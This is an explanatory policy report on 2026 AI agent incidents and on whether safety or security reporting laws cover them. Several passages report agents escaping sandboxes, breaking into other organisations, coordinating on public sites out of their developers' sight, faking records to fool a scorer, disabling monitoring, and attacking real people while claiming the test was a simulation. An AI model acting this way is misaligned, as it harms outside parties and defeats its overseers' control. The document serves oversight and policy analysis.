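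UK AISI filed its August report under "Cyber & Autonomous Systems", and its alignment inquiry came later. In October, UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) described alignment as "an additional dimension" of the incident, alongside the institute's work on sandboxes and monitoring. AISI filed the accompanying paper under "Alignment", although the paper's title calls the event a "Security Incident".

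*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5. The paper recommends that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model writes that it is in a simulation.

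Anthropic's alignment team published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) the same day. AISI's security staff handled the emergency in July, and two groups of alignment researchers explained the behaviour nearly three months later. That order is sensible because staff can stop a test long before they understand why a model misbehaved. It becomes dangerous if an organisation repairs its systems and restarts the same tests before anyone has looked at the model, as OpenAI did on 7 July.

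The table compares how the three organisations learned that their agents had acted against outsiders and how their descriptions changed.

| | How it found out | Delay | First description | Later description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A security alert, then credentials that matched Hugging Face's | About nine days from the start of the intrusion | "Unprecedented cyber incident" | Misalignment, and a "warning shot" |
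| Anthropic | Searches of old transcripts | About seven months for the earliest incident | "Closer to operational failures" | Misalignment |
| AISI | A security alert about data leaving through Tor | Up to three days | "Security incident" | A security incident in which alignment failures played a part |

The delays depended more on monitoring than on what the organisations called the incidents. AISI and OpenAI both had an alert that eventually led them to the agents, while Anthropic had to search for them afterwards. Three organisations are too few to prove anything, and the incidents differed in scale. But all three organisations eventually described a failure of alignment, whatever they had called it at first.

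### Tens of thousands of "security incidents"

Outsiders discovered some of the later cases. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that researchers had found traces of OpenAI's agents on a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. From May to July, the agents edited the wiki almost 30 times, adding links that other agents could use in their own tasks. Independent researchers also found more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites, where agents were working together on a problem about cancer statistics in Iowa. Such messages are evidence that agents were coordinating where their developer couldn't easily see them, even if the messages do little harm and don't breach the security of a site that lets anyone post.

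Later that month Axios reported a far larger number. Unnamed sources cited by Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of "security incidents". The term covered behaviour such as creating message boards, escaping from sandboxes, hijacking websites and trying to get around monitors. It also covered failed attempts and tests in which the companies deliberately tried to make models misbehave. Most of the incidents were not known to have caused real-world harm.

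The article mostly discusses control and misalignment, so "security" in the headline doesn't mean that tens of thousands of outside systems had been hacked. The total partly reflects how much testing the companies do. Anthropic reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape from a sandbox in 1.5% of runs of a test it couldn't solve without escaping. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts, even if none succeeded.

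The companies couldn't dismiss the incidents as harmless tests. OpenAI had recently disclosed that its agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users and breached an Australian government website. It paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards and alignment. According to Mills, some people at OpenAI regarded the Hugging Face break-in as a one-off and expected later disclosures to be less severe, while other AI executives and safety researchers doubted that companies could prevent all such behaviour.

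Incident counts would be more informative if companies separated attempts from successes and tests from ordinary use, and reported how many runs they had checked. Otherwise, a company that searches its records thoroughly could appear less safe than one that hardly looks. Anthropic found its fourth break-in only because it went through its transcripts again.

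## What changed when governments moved from "safety" to "security"?

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The US government removed "Safety" from its own institute's name in June 2025, and the international network of such institutes dropped the word that December. British ministers said the new name had not changed AISI's work, while critics said it left out a class of harms. Documents from before and after the change support the critics on bias and the ministers on most other issues.

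### What the words meant in 2023

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from January 2023 for organisations that build or use AI, lists "safe" and "secure and resilient" as two of the seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. Safety concerns danger to people, property and the environment, while security concerns confidentiality, integrity and availability. Fairness is a separate characteristic, so a biased hiring model could be safe and secure in NIST's terms and still be untrustworthy.

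That November, 28 countries and the EU agreed to the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes it as a declaration "on AI safety", but the declaration used "safety" much more broadly than NIST had. It attributed the risks of the most advanced models to both deliberate misuse and unintended problems of control, and singled out cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. It also mentioned bias, privacy and human rights, the breadth that John Tasioulas complained about.

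The UK opened its institute the same week, with both AI safety and AI security in its scope. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) acknowledges that people disagree about the key terms and offers working definitions. It defines AI safety as "the understanding, prevention, and mitigation of harms from AI", whether those harms are deliberate or accidental, and whether they are physical, psychological, social or economic. It defines AI security as protecting AI models, and systems that contain them, from attacks by malicious actors.

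In effect, these definitions use the direction test instead of the intent test. Under them, a fraudster who gets a chatbot to write convincing emails creates a safety problem, because the harm comes from the AI.

The founding paper also listed four priorities for the institute's early tests:

- abilities that would help criminals or weapon makers
- effects on society, including "biased outputs and reasoning" and "systemic discrimination"
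- the strength of safeguards and the security of model weights
- loss of control, for example through models that deceive their operators or copy themselves

The institute wasn't a regulator. It would not certify any system as safe, and companies would keep responsibility for their own releases.

### The minister's letter

Peter Kyle, then the UK technology secretary, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later, in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that "Security" better reflected the institute's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would get a new criminal misuse team, working with the Home Office,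 and would take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed.

Almost everything on Kyle's list is a safety problem by the founding paper's definitions. Using a model to plan a chemical attack, for example, doesn't involve attacking the model. Kyle used "security" to mean the security of the country and its people, while the founding paper used it to mean the security of AI systems. A security engineer who knew only the institute's new name might expect its staff to work mainly on protecting model weights from theft.

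The letter also still included risks that don't involve an attacker. Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for its warning that risks might come "from the models themselves". He thought the government must not ignore these risks, although it didn't yet know how large they were.

The timing suggests that the name may have been chosen partly for an American audience. In the same week, the UK had joined the US in refusing to sign a declaration on AI at a summit in Paris. Axios reported that Vice President JD Vance told the summit that policies for growth should come before AI safety regulation. The British government, however, said it didn't sign because the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and didn't address harder questions about national security.

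### Had the work really stayed the same?

The government repeatedly claimed that little had changed. Kyle said in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute's work "won't change", although he promised a "renewed focus" in the same sentence. In his written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he described the name as a better match for priorities the team had "always focussed on". A spokesperson for his department made the strongest claim, quoted in UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a ‘downgrade’ of ethics standards*, that bias and freedom of speech "have never been priorities for the Institute".

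The spokesperson's claim about bias contradicts the institute's founding document, which lists bias under the heading "Evaluation priorities" and suggests tools for finding it in training data. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* pointed out that Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who set up the institute, had promised it would explore "all the risks from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme ones.

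The institute's actual work gives the government a better argument. Its first published test results, from May 2024, covered chemistry and biology, cyberattacks, autonomous agents and jailbreaks, but not bias. Ian Hogarth, who has chaired the institute since it opened, said its focus had been on security "from the start". There is some support for this in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, which says the institute inherited an advisory board whose members came from fields including national security. So bias seems to have been a stated priority that got little attention, and the renaming ended any expectation that it would get more.

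Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of data and AI on society, was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from the scope. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and warned that neglecting such risks could turn the public against AI. He also said it was unclear whether the government had any other plan to address them. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the move a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". He worried that the largest internet platforms would be left to decide what data goes into AI models.

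Kyle answered that his department handled bias elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance, which helps organisations check the systems they use. There is a reasonable case for this division, since anyone can test a public chatbot for bias, while the founding paper argued that only governments can run tests related to national security because those tests require very sensitive knowledge.

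But outsiders can usually do so only after the company has released the model. The leading companies had promised the institute's predecessor priority access to their systems, and the schemes Kyle named don't obviously replace a tester that has such access. According to SC Media UK, Andy Burnham's government abolished Kyle's department in 2026 and divided its responsibilities between three others, which makes Birtwistle's question harder to answer.

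### AISI under its new name

The table follows the founding paper's four priorities through Kyle's letter and into the institute's later work.

| Priority in November 2023 | Kyle's letter, February 2025 | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Help for criminals and weapon makers | Kept, with a new criminal misuse team | Tests of how well open and closed models can hack |
| Effects on society | Bias and freedom of speech excluded | A large study of how AI models persuade people |
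| Safeguards and system security | Not mentioned separately | Grants for research on preventing misuse |
| Loss of control | Kept, as a risk from the models themselves | Alignment research, and a warning to the prime minister in November 2026 |

The founding paper listed persuasion alongside bias as a possible effect on society, and in October 2026 the AI Security Institute still featured its persuasion study, published in *Science*, on its home page. A hostile government could use a persuasive model to interfere in an election, so the subject fits the new name in a way that unfair hiring scores don't. The name may therefore have influenced which social harms the institute went on studying, although the founding paper also listed persuasion as a form of misuse.

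Work on misalignment grew. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* announced grants of up to £200,000 from the first fund created under the new name. The fund covered "oversight and control" of highly capable systems as well as misuse and the protection of critical industries. AISI's May 2025 research agenda included alignment and control, meaning ways to limit the damage a misaligned model can do. In July 2025 AISI announced the Alignment Project, a £15 million international fund. In October 2026 AISI researchers were investigating why Mythos 5 had attacked real people during the institute's own test.

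The leadership also stayed much the same. Hogarth was chair before and after the change. Jade Leung, who helped establish the institute, was its chief technology officer until September 2026, when she became vice-chair. The Cabinet Office's announcement, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), describes her field as "AI safety and security".

The institute also kept its funding. In 2023 the government promised to continue its 2024–25 level of funding every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) adds another £120 million, without specifying the period. The Treasury listed this under "AI Security", beside a laboratory for detecting biological threats and a programme of AI cyber defences. Having "Security" in its name may have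 helped the institute get the money, since it fits easily into such a package. But ministers would probably have funded it under the old name too, after a summer in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems.

Adopting the word "security" also did not bring the AI Security Institute closer to the officials who handle ordinary computer security. The institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, while SC Media UK reports that responsibility for cybersecurity policy went to an expanded culture department.

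By late 2026 the prime minister was talking about safety again. On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee about a letter from AISI, quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Though "highly uncertain", AISI believed that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. It wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence" they would be adequate for much more capable systems. AISI's main concern was that AI might soon improve itself without human involvement, a possibility the founding paper had placed under loss of control three years earlier.

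Burnham plans to put AI at the top of the agenda when the UK leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he wants an agreement on "AI safety" called the Manchester Compact. The first of its four principles is that AI should do what people want and that people should be able to notice when it goes wrong and step in. AISI will publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting.

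The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) interprets the renaming in a third way, as reflecting a "broader mandate" that includes both safety and security. This is historically wrong, because the institute covered both from its first day, but it fairly describes the institute in 2026.

On this evidence, bias was the main subject the institute lost, and ministers could have dropped it without changing the name. The new name probably made the decision easier to defend and harder to reverse. Anyone who now proposes that the institute test models for discrimination has to explain why discrimination is a security issue.

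### How the US institute lost the word

Americans were arguing about the scope of their AI safety institute well before Donald Trump returned to office. The institute was part of NIST, whose staff specialise in measurement. In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that some NIST staff objected to the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, because they feared his links to movements concerned with existential risk would damage the agency's reputation for objectivity. He became the institute's head of AI safety the next month.

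Congress disagreed about the name too in 2024. A Senate bill would have given the AI Safety Institute a permanent legal basis, while a House bill would have set up a "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability" to do similar work. Neither became law, but some legislators clearly wanted a substitute for "safety".

The institute's work had also moved towards national security under President Biden. In October 2024 a presidential memorandum made it the government's main contact for AI companies that volunteered their models for testing. A month later the institute set up a taskforce with the defence, energy and homeland security departments.

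Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the name change on 3 June 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) calls the new Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) "Pro-Innovation" and "Pro-Science". According to a NIST slide (2025), CAISI would remain inside NIST and be industry's "primary point of contact" for testing, much the same role Biden's memorandum had given its predecessor.

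Unlike Kyle, Lutnick didn't replace "safety" with "security". CIO Dive reported that he complained of "censorship and regulations" introduced "under the guise of national security". Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, had told Axios in February that he worried people would start treating AI safety as a censorship issue. Yet most of the work Lutnick gave the centre concerned national security. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reports that it was to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and on harmful foreign influence through other countries' AI systems.

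Observers disagreed about how much the change mattered. MacKenzie welcomed it as "the continuation of the Institute’s core mission under a new name" in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, which an advocacy group published. Carvao (2025) argued that the new name marked a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competition with other countries.

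The centre's publications give both of them some support. In late 2024 the US and UK institutes jointly published tests of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, covering biology, hacking and software development. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, using many of the same kinds of methods. It found, for example, that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. But CAISI also counted how often the models repeated inaccurate claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party, treating a model's political statements as a matter of foreign influence. Britain had just told its own institute not to focus on freedom of speech.

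### A second renaming in Washington

The American centre, CAISI, changed its name again in 2026. On 29 September Trump ordered federal departments to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, notes that existing legal definitions stayed the same for the time being. Officials take the new term at least half seriously. Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, describes the homeland security secretary correcting a reporter who said "AI" in a question about the failure that had just grounded every flight in the country.

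The centre had more serious problems than its name. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget. A new director arrived in April 2026 and lost the job within days. The next one resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been filling in. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed.

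Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear this will let politicians alter or suppress findings, while others think it could bring the centre more influence and money. The White House has been secretive too. It finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August and still hadn't released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September.

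The second renaming is unlikely to have caused any of this, because the centre had stopped publishing before Trump issued his order. The first renaming is a more plausible influence, since a centre that exists to help industry innovate has less obvious reason to publish bad news about industry's products than one that exists to make them safe. But CAISI did publish evaluations for a while under its first new name, so a lack of money, stable leadership and independence looks like a better explanation. AISI also dropped "Safety" from its name, yet it still publishes research and can tell the prime minister in public that current safety techniques may not be good enough.

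### An international network without either word

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with nine countries and the EU as members. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The old name had become awkward because two of its most prominent members no longer had "safety" in their names. Other members' institutes, including those of Canada, Japan and Singapore, still did. Canada's institute is abbreviated CAISI, as the American centre was before its second renaming.

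The new name describes what the members do without specifying which harms they look for. This probably makes cooperation easier, since a government can share a method for testing agents without agreeing that discrimination is a safety problem. It also gives outsiders fewer grounds to complain if the network ignores a harm.

The network had started to test for security problems while it was still a network of safety institutes. In July 2025 its members completed a joint exercise in which they tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking ability, and also tested in several languages. The later change of name therefore can't have been the reason they chose these subjects. By late 2026 the UK was also pursuing international standards through the G20, whose members include China, and the word "safety" had returned in that work.

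### Languages with one word for both

Some of the network's members could not have had this argument in their own language, because the same word can mean safety or security. France's institute, founded in early 2025, is the Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle. *Sécurité* can mean either, so the institute could join a network of "safety institutes" and remain in it when the British preferred "security". Spanish *seguridad* and German *Sicherheit* can also mean both. Euronews' *US-AI-Sicherheitszentrum CAISSI* (2026) calls the American centre a *Sicherheitszentrum*, which can mean either "safety centre" or "security centre".

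The Chinese word *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security", causes the most trouble because so many people outside China read Chinese AI policy in translation. A translator who uses *anquan* for both English words would give AISI the same Chinese name before and after February 2025, so Kyle's announcement would appear to change nothing. Someone translating into English has to choose between "safety" and "security", and the choice affects what readers think the Chinese government is regulating.

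In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published a technical document on chatbots and other generative AI services. Its Chinese title uses the word *anquan*, which TC260 translated as "security" ("Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service") and CSET translated as "safety" ("Basic Safety Requirements"). An English reader of the first title will probably expect rules about hackers and stolen data, while the second suggests rules to stop a product from hurting its users.

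Much of the document is about neither. It lists 31 risks in the text that a service might produce or learn from, including incitement to overthrow the state, discrimination by ethnicity or sex, violations of business secrets and privacy, and inaccurate answers in services such as medical advice. A company may not train on a source if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or harmful. Its model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

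Those percentages are failure rates on prepared questions, so a model could meet the 95% requirement even if an attacker could reliably get past its refusals. The title "security requirements" may therefore lead readers to expect a stricter test than the document contains.

Each translation can also mislead readers. A British official who read "security" in Kyle's sense would not expect a rule against discrimination, because Kyle had excluded bias from his security institute's work. Someone who read "safety" might cite the document as evidence that China and Western governments want the same protections, and overlook that it also enforces political censorship.

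A separate Chinese word for security, such as *anbao*, might work in a rule about stolen model weights. But in this document, the drafters would have had to choose a word for each of the 31 risks. Incitement to overthrow the state, for example, would count as security only in Kyle's sense of national security.

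## Which laws apply to each kind of incident, and who gets the report?

An AI failure can trigger two kinds of reporting duty. Cybersecurity and data-breach laws apply when a computer system, or the data on it, is compromised. The newer AI laws apply when a model causes serious harm, escapes its developer's control or deceives the people running it. An AI agent that breaks into another company's systems may trigger both duties, or neither if it does too little damage.

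A company can't change its legal duties by calling a failure a safety issue or a security issue, because each law has its own definitions. Those definitions reflect the kinds of incidents lawmakers expected, and few lawmakers expected an intrusion that no person had directed.

### Duties on the victim and duties on the developer

Data-breach laws mostly require whoever holds the data to report the breach. California requires a business to tell state residents when an unauthorised person has acquired certain unencrypted information about them, such as medical records. Since January 2026, the business has had 30 days to do this. It must also notify the state attorney general if the breach affects more than 500 residents. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives an organisation 72 hours to tell its data protection authority about a breach of personal data, unless the breach is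 unlikely to put anyone at risk. The GDPR covers accidents as well as attacks, so the organisation doesn't have to establish intent before reporting.

In July 2026, these duties would have fallen on the victim, Hugging Face, and only if OpenAI's agents had reached personal data. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that month that it was still unclear whether the agents had taken customer or partner data. A developer can also have these duties. OpenAI held the data when its agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users, so it may have had to notify a European authority if any of those users were in the EU.

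Other cybersecurity laws cover disruption as well as stolen data. The EU's NIS2 Directive requires operators in certain sectors, including energy, health and cloud computing, to send an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident. They must indicate whether they suspect a malicious act, but must send the warning either way. In the US, a publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face was publicly traded in July. A 2022 federal law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report incidents within 72 hours, but only once CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has issued final rules, which it hadn't done by the start of 2026.

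AI laws put the duty to report on the developer instead. This makes sense because a victim may know little about the cause. Hugging Face could describe the intrusion in detail, but it didn't know whose model had carried it out or that OpenAI had switched off safeguards for a test.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning developers that train a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and it requires them to report every critical safety incident. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds:

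1. Someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception doesn't count if it happens during an evaluation designed to elicit it.

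A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

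The law calls all of these "safety" incidents, but the first is an ordinary security failure that leads to an injury. If a thief copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft as a critical safety incident until somebody got hurt, even though most security engineers would consider it a serious breach immediately.

New York and Illinois have adopted the same definition of a critical safety incident. New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so California's law was the only one of the three in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

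The deadlines and recipients differ by state. A developer in California has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. In New York it will have 72 hours to tell the Department of Financial Services, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The choice makes some sense because the department has for years received reports of cyberattacks on banks, also within 72 hours. In Illinois, the report will go to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The 72 hours will start when the developer has enough information to reasonably believe that an incident occurred. California and Illinois also require a developer to alert a suitable public authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious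 injury.

These reports can be very short. California asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* and *New York Amends the RAISE Act* list much the same contents for reports in those states.

California exempts the reports from its public records law, but the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The public may therefore never read the reports, and outsiders can't easily check whether a developer has filed one.

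SB 53 also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents through the same channel as developers, so a victim such as Hugging Face could file a report. However, the Office of Emergency Services has to review only the developers' reports. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The law protects certain employees who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable colleague about a specific and substantial danger. It doesn't list outside evaluators such as METR among those recipients, so the protection might not cover the kind of disclosure at issue in OpenAI's October dismissals.

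### Did OpenAI have to tell California?

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compares the Hugging Face break-in with the shared state definition and concludes that OpenAI arguably didn't have to report it. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the fourth category could apply, and that category requires all of its conditions to be met.

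Their first doubt was whether the agents had been deceptive. Getting around OpenAI's restrictions and trying to use stolen information in its test might count as deception. But the agents may simply have used every available means to solve the task, and in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they did.

Arnold and Llerena saw the exception for evaluations as less of an obstacle. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability, but it hadn't designed the test to make them deceive anyone or attack a real company. KQED, however, wrote that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the text better, because the exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour.

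The condition about increased catastrophic risk was the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena accepted that an agent that can hack without supervision could do more damage, but noted that almost any more capable model could too. They thought a break-in with limited financial harm and no injuries fell far short of the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses in the definition.

METR's August findings strengthen the case for deception. Some agents had faked records, and the main aim of the attack was to learn how to fool the scorer. Whether that meets the first condition depends on whether an automated scorer is part of a developer's "controls or monitoring". OpenAI could argue that the scorer only marks a test. The state could answer that developers use test scores to decide which safeguards a model needs, so a model that fakes its score is undermining a control.

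The findings are less conclusive about catastrophic risk. The break-in did involve two of the behaviours in the definition, an unsupervised cyberattack and a model evading its developer's control, so the remaining dispute is about scale. OpenAI could also argue that it already knew from earlier tests how well its models could hack, so the incident demonstrated no *increase* in risk. This would be an awkward result, because a developer that had measured a danger carefully would have less to report when it occurred.

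California officials agreed that SB 53 didn't apply, saying the hack had not met the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

A later discovery comes closer to the fourth category. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Turning off monitoring is much more clearly an attack on a developer's controls than fooling a scorer. If it happened in ordinary work, the exception for evaluations wouldn't apply. The state would still have to show that the agents used deception and that the incident demonstrated a greater risk of catastrophe.

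Arnold and Llerena's main objection is that a developer may have to investigate an incident to find out whether it meets the conditions, although the purpose of a report is to start an investigation. The Illinois law reduces this problem slightly, because a developer needs only a reasonable belief that the incident meets the conditions. But the developer must have that belief about every condition, including the increase in catastrophic risk.

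An earlier deadline wouldn't have helped much in July. OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public the next day, before either a 72-hour deadline (23 July) or California's 15-day deadline (4 August) would have expired. But people lacked detail. Arnold and Llerena, for example, wanted to know how strong the sandbox was and whether anything similar had happened before. The answer to the second question included the message board that staff saw in May, which OpenAI didn't describe publicly until late August. SB 53's list of required contents wouldn't have forced OpenAI to mention it sooner.

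One proposal is that developers should report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. That could include unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in hacking or biology, and failures of safety or security, whether or not anyone is harmed. Under this rule, a developer wouldn't need to decide whether a failure was a safety or a security issue before reporting it.

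A large testing programme may produce thousands of escape attempts, and a state office can't read a separate report on each one. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports and file others at regular intervals. They would also let companies send a brief notice during an emergency and add details later. This seems workable for failed attempts inside a company, provided that a break-in at another company still requires its own report.

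### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. It must also provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical equipment it runs on. The same company therefore has both a safety duty and a security duty, and the AI Office supervises both.

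A "serious incident" is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four results:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This is broader than California's list because it has no billion-dollar minimum and includes violations of rights. It still depends on harm, so a break-in that ends before anyone loses much might not qualify.

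The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI fills part of that gap. Developers can sign it voluntarily and use it to show that they comply with the Act, and OpenAI signed in 2025. Its "Safety and Security" chapter, which is about the most capable models, covers loss of control, AI-assisted cyberattacks and protection of the weights. It counts a model that copies its own weights as a possible insider threat. Intent matters very little under the code, because the developer has to guard against thieves, dishonest employees and the model itself.

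The code also sets deadlines based on the kind of harm. A signatory has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm. It must then send updates and a final report with a root cause analysis. Developers must also include relevant patterns from their monitoring, such as near misses. OpenAI might well have had to describe what its staff saw in May and June, which California's short form wouldn't have required.

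These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission couldn't fine developers for breaking them until 2 August 2026. OpenAI therefore had a duty when the break-in happened, but the Commission couldn't yet fine it for ignoring that duty.

OpenAI did tell the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the incident was reportable under the Act but that later ones may not be. Their doubt is reasonable for at least two reasons. An incident must involve serious harm to be reportable, and the Act generally exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. OpenAI had already released GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, but an unreleased research model carried out most of the attack. If the next break-in involves only unreleased models, the developer can argue that the Act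 doesn't apply.

This would leave a gap where the danger may be greatest. Developers often have stronger models in testing than on sale, and they sometimes remove safeguards to measure what those models can do. The Act covers testing in real-world conditions, so a regulator might argue that a test met that description once the agents reached the internet. But lawmakers wrote that phrase with planned trials in mind, and a court might not apply it to an escape.

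Bastians and Herbosch call the summer's events "AI safety incidents", while Arnold and Llerena use "AI Security Incident" in their title. Both pairs analysed the same kind of law in the same way, so the choice of word did not affect their legal conclusions.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, by contrast, regulates the security of products with digital elements, which include most software sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product has had to warn a national cybersecurity response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours, then send a fuller notification within 72 hours. Most of the Act's other duties start in December 2027.

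OpenAI's agents exploited an unknown flaw in Artifactory, a server made by JFrog. If this happened today, the Cyber Resilience Act might require JFrog to report the flaw, but it would place no duty on OpenAI as the server's user. The Act defines an actively exploited vulnerability as one that a "malicious actor" has exploited without the system owner's permission, and it is debatable whether an agent that nobody told to break in is a malicious actor. The old assumption that security problems come from people with bad intentions could therefore affect whether JFrog has to report. A cautious manufacturer would probably report the flaw anyway, since other attackers could use it too.

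### The Hugging Face break-in under each law

The table shows how the main laws apply to the break-in. For laws that weren't yet in force in July 2026, the last column shows what would probably happen if the same events occurred after the law took effect.

| Law | In force in July 2026? | Who reports, to whom and how soon | Trigger | Does the break-in qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes | OpenAI, to the Office of Emergency Services, in 15 days | A critical safety incident | Arguably not, according to Arnold and Llerena. The state said it fell below the threshold. |
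| New York RAISE Act | No, starts 1 January 2027 | OpenAI, to the Department of Financial Services, in 72 hours | The same as California's | The same doubts apply |
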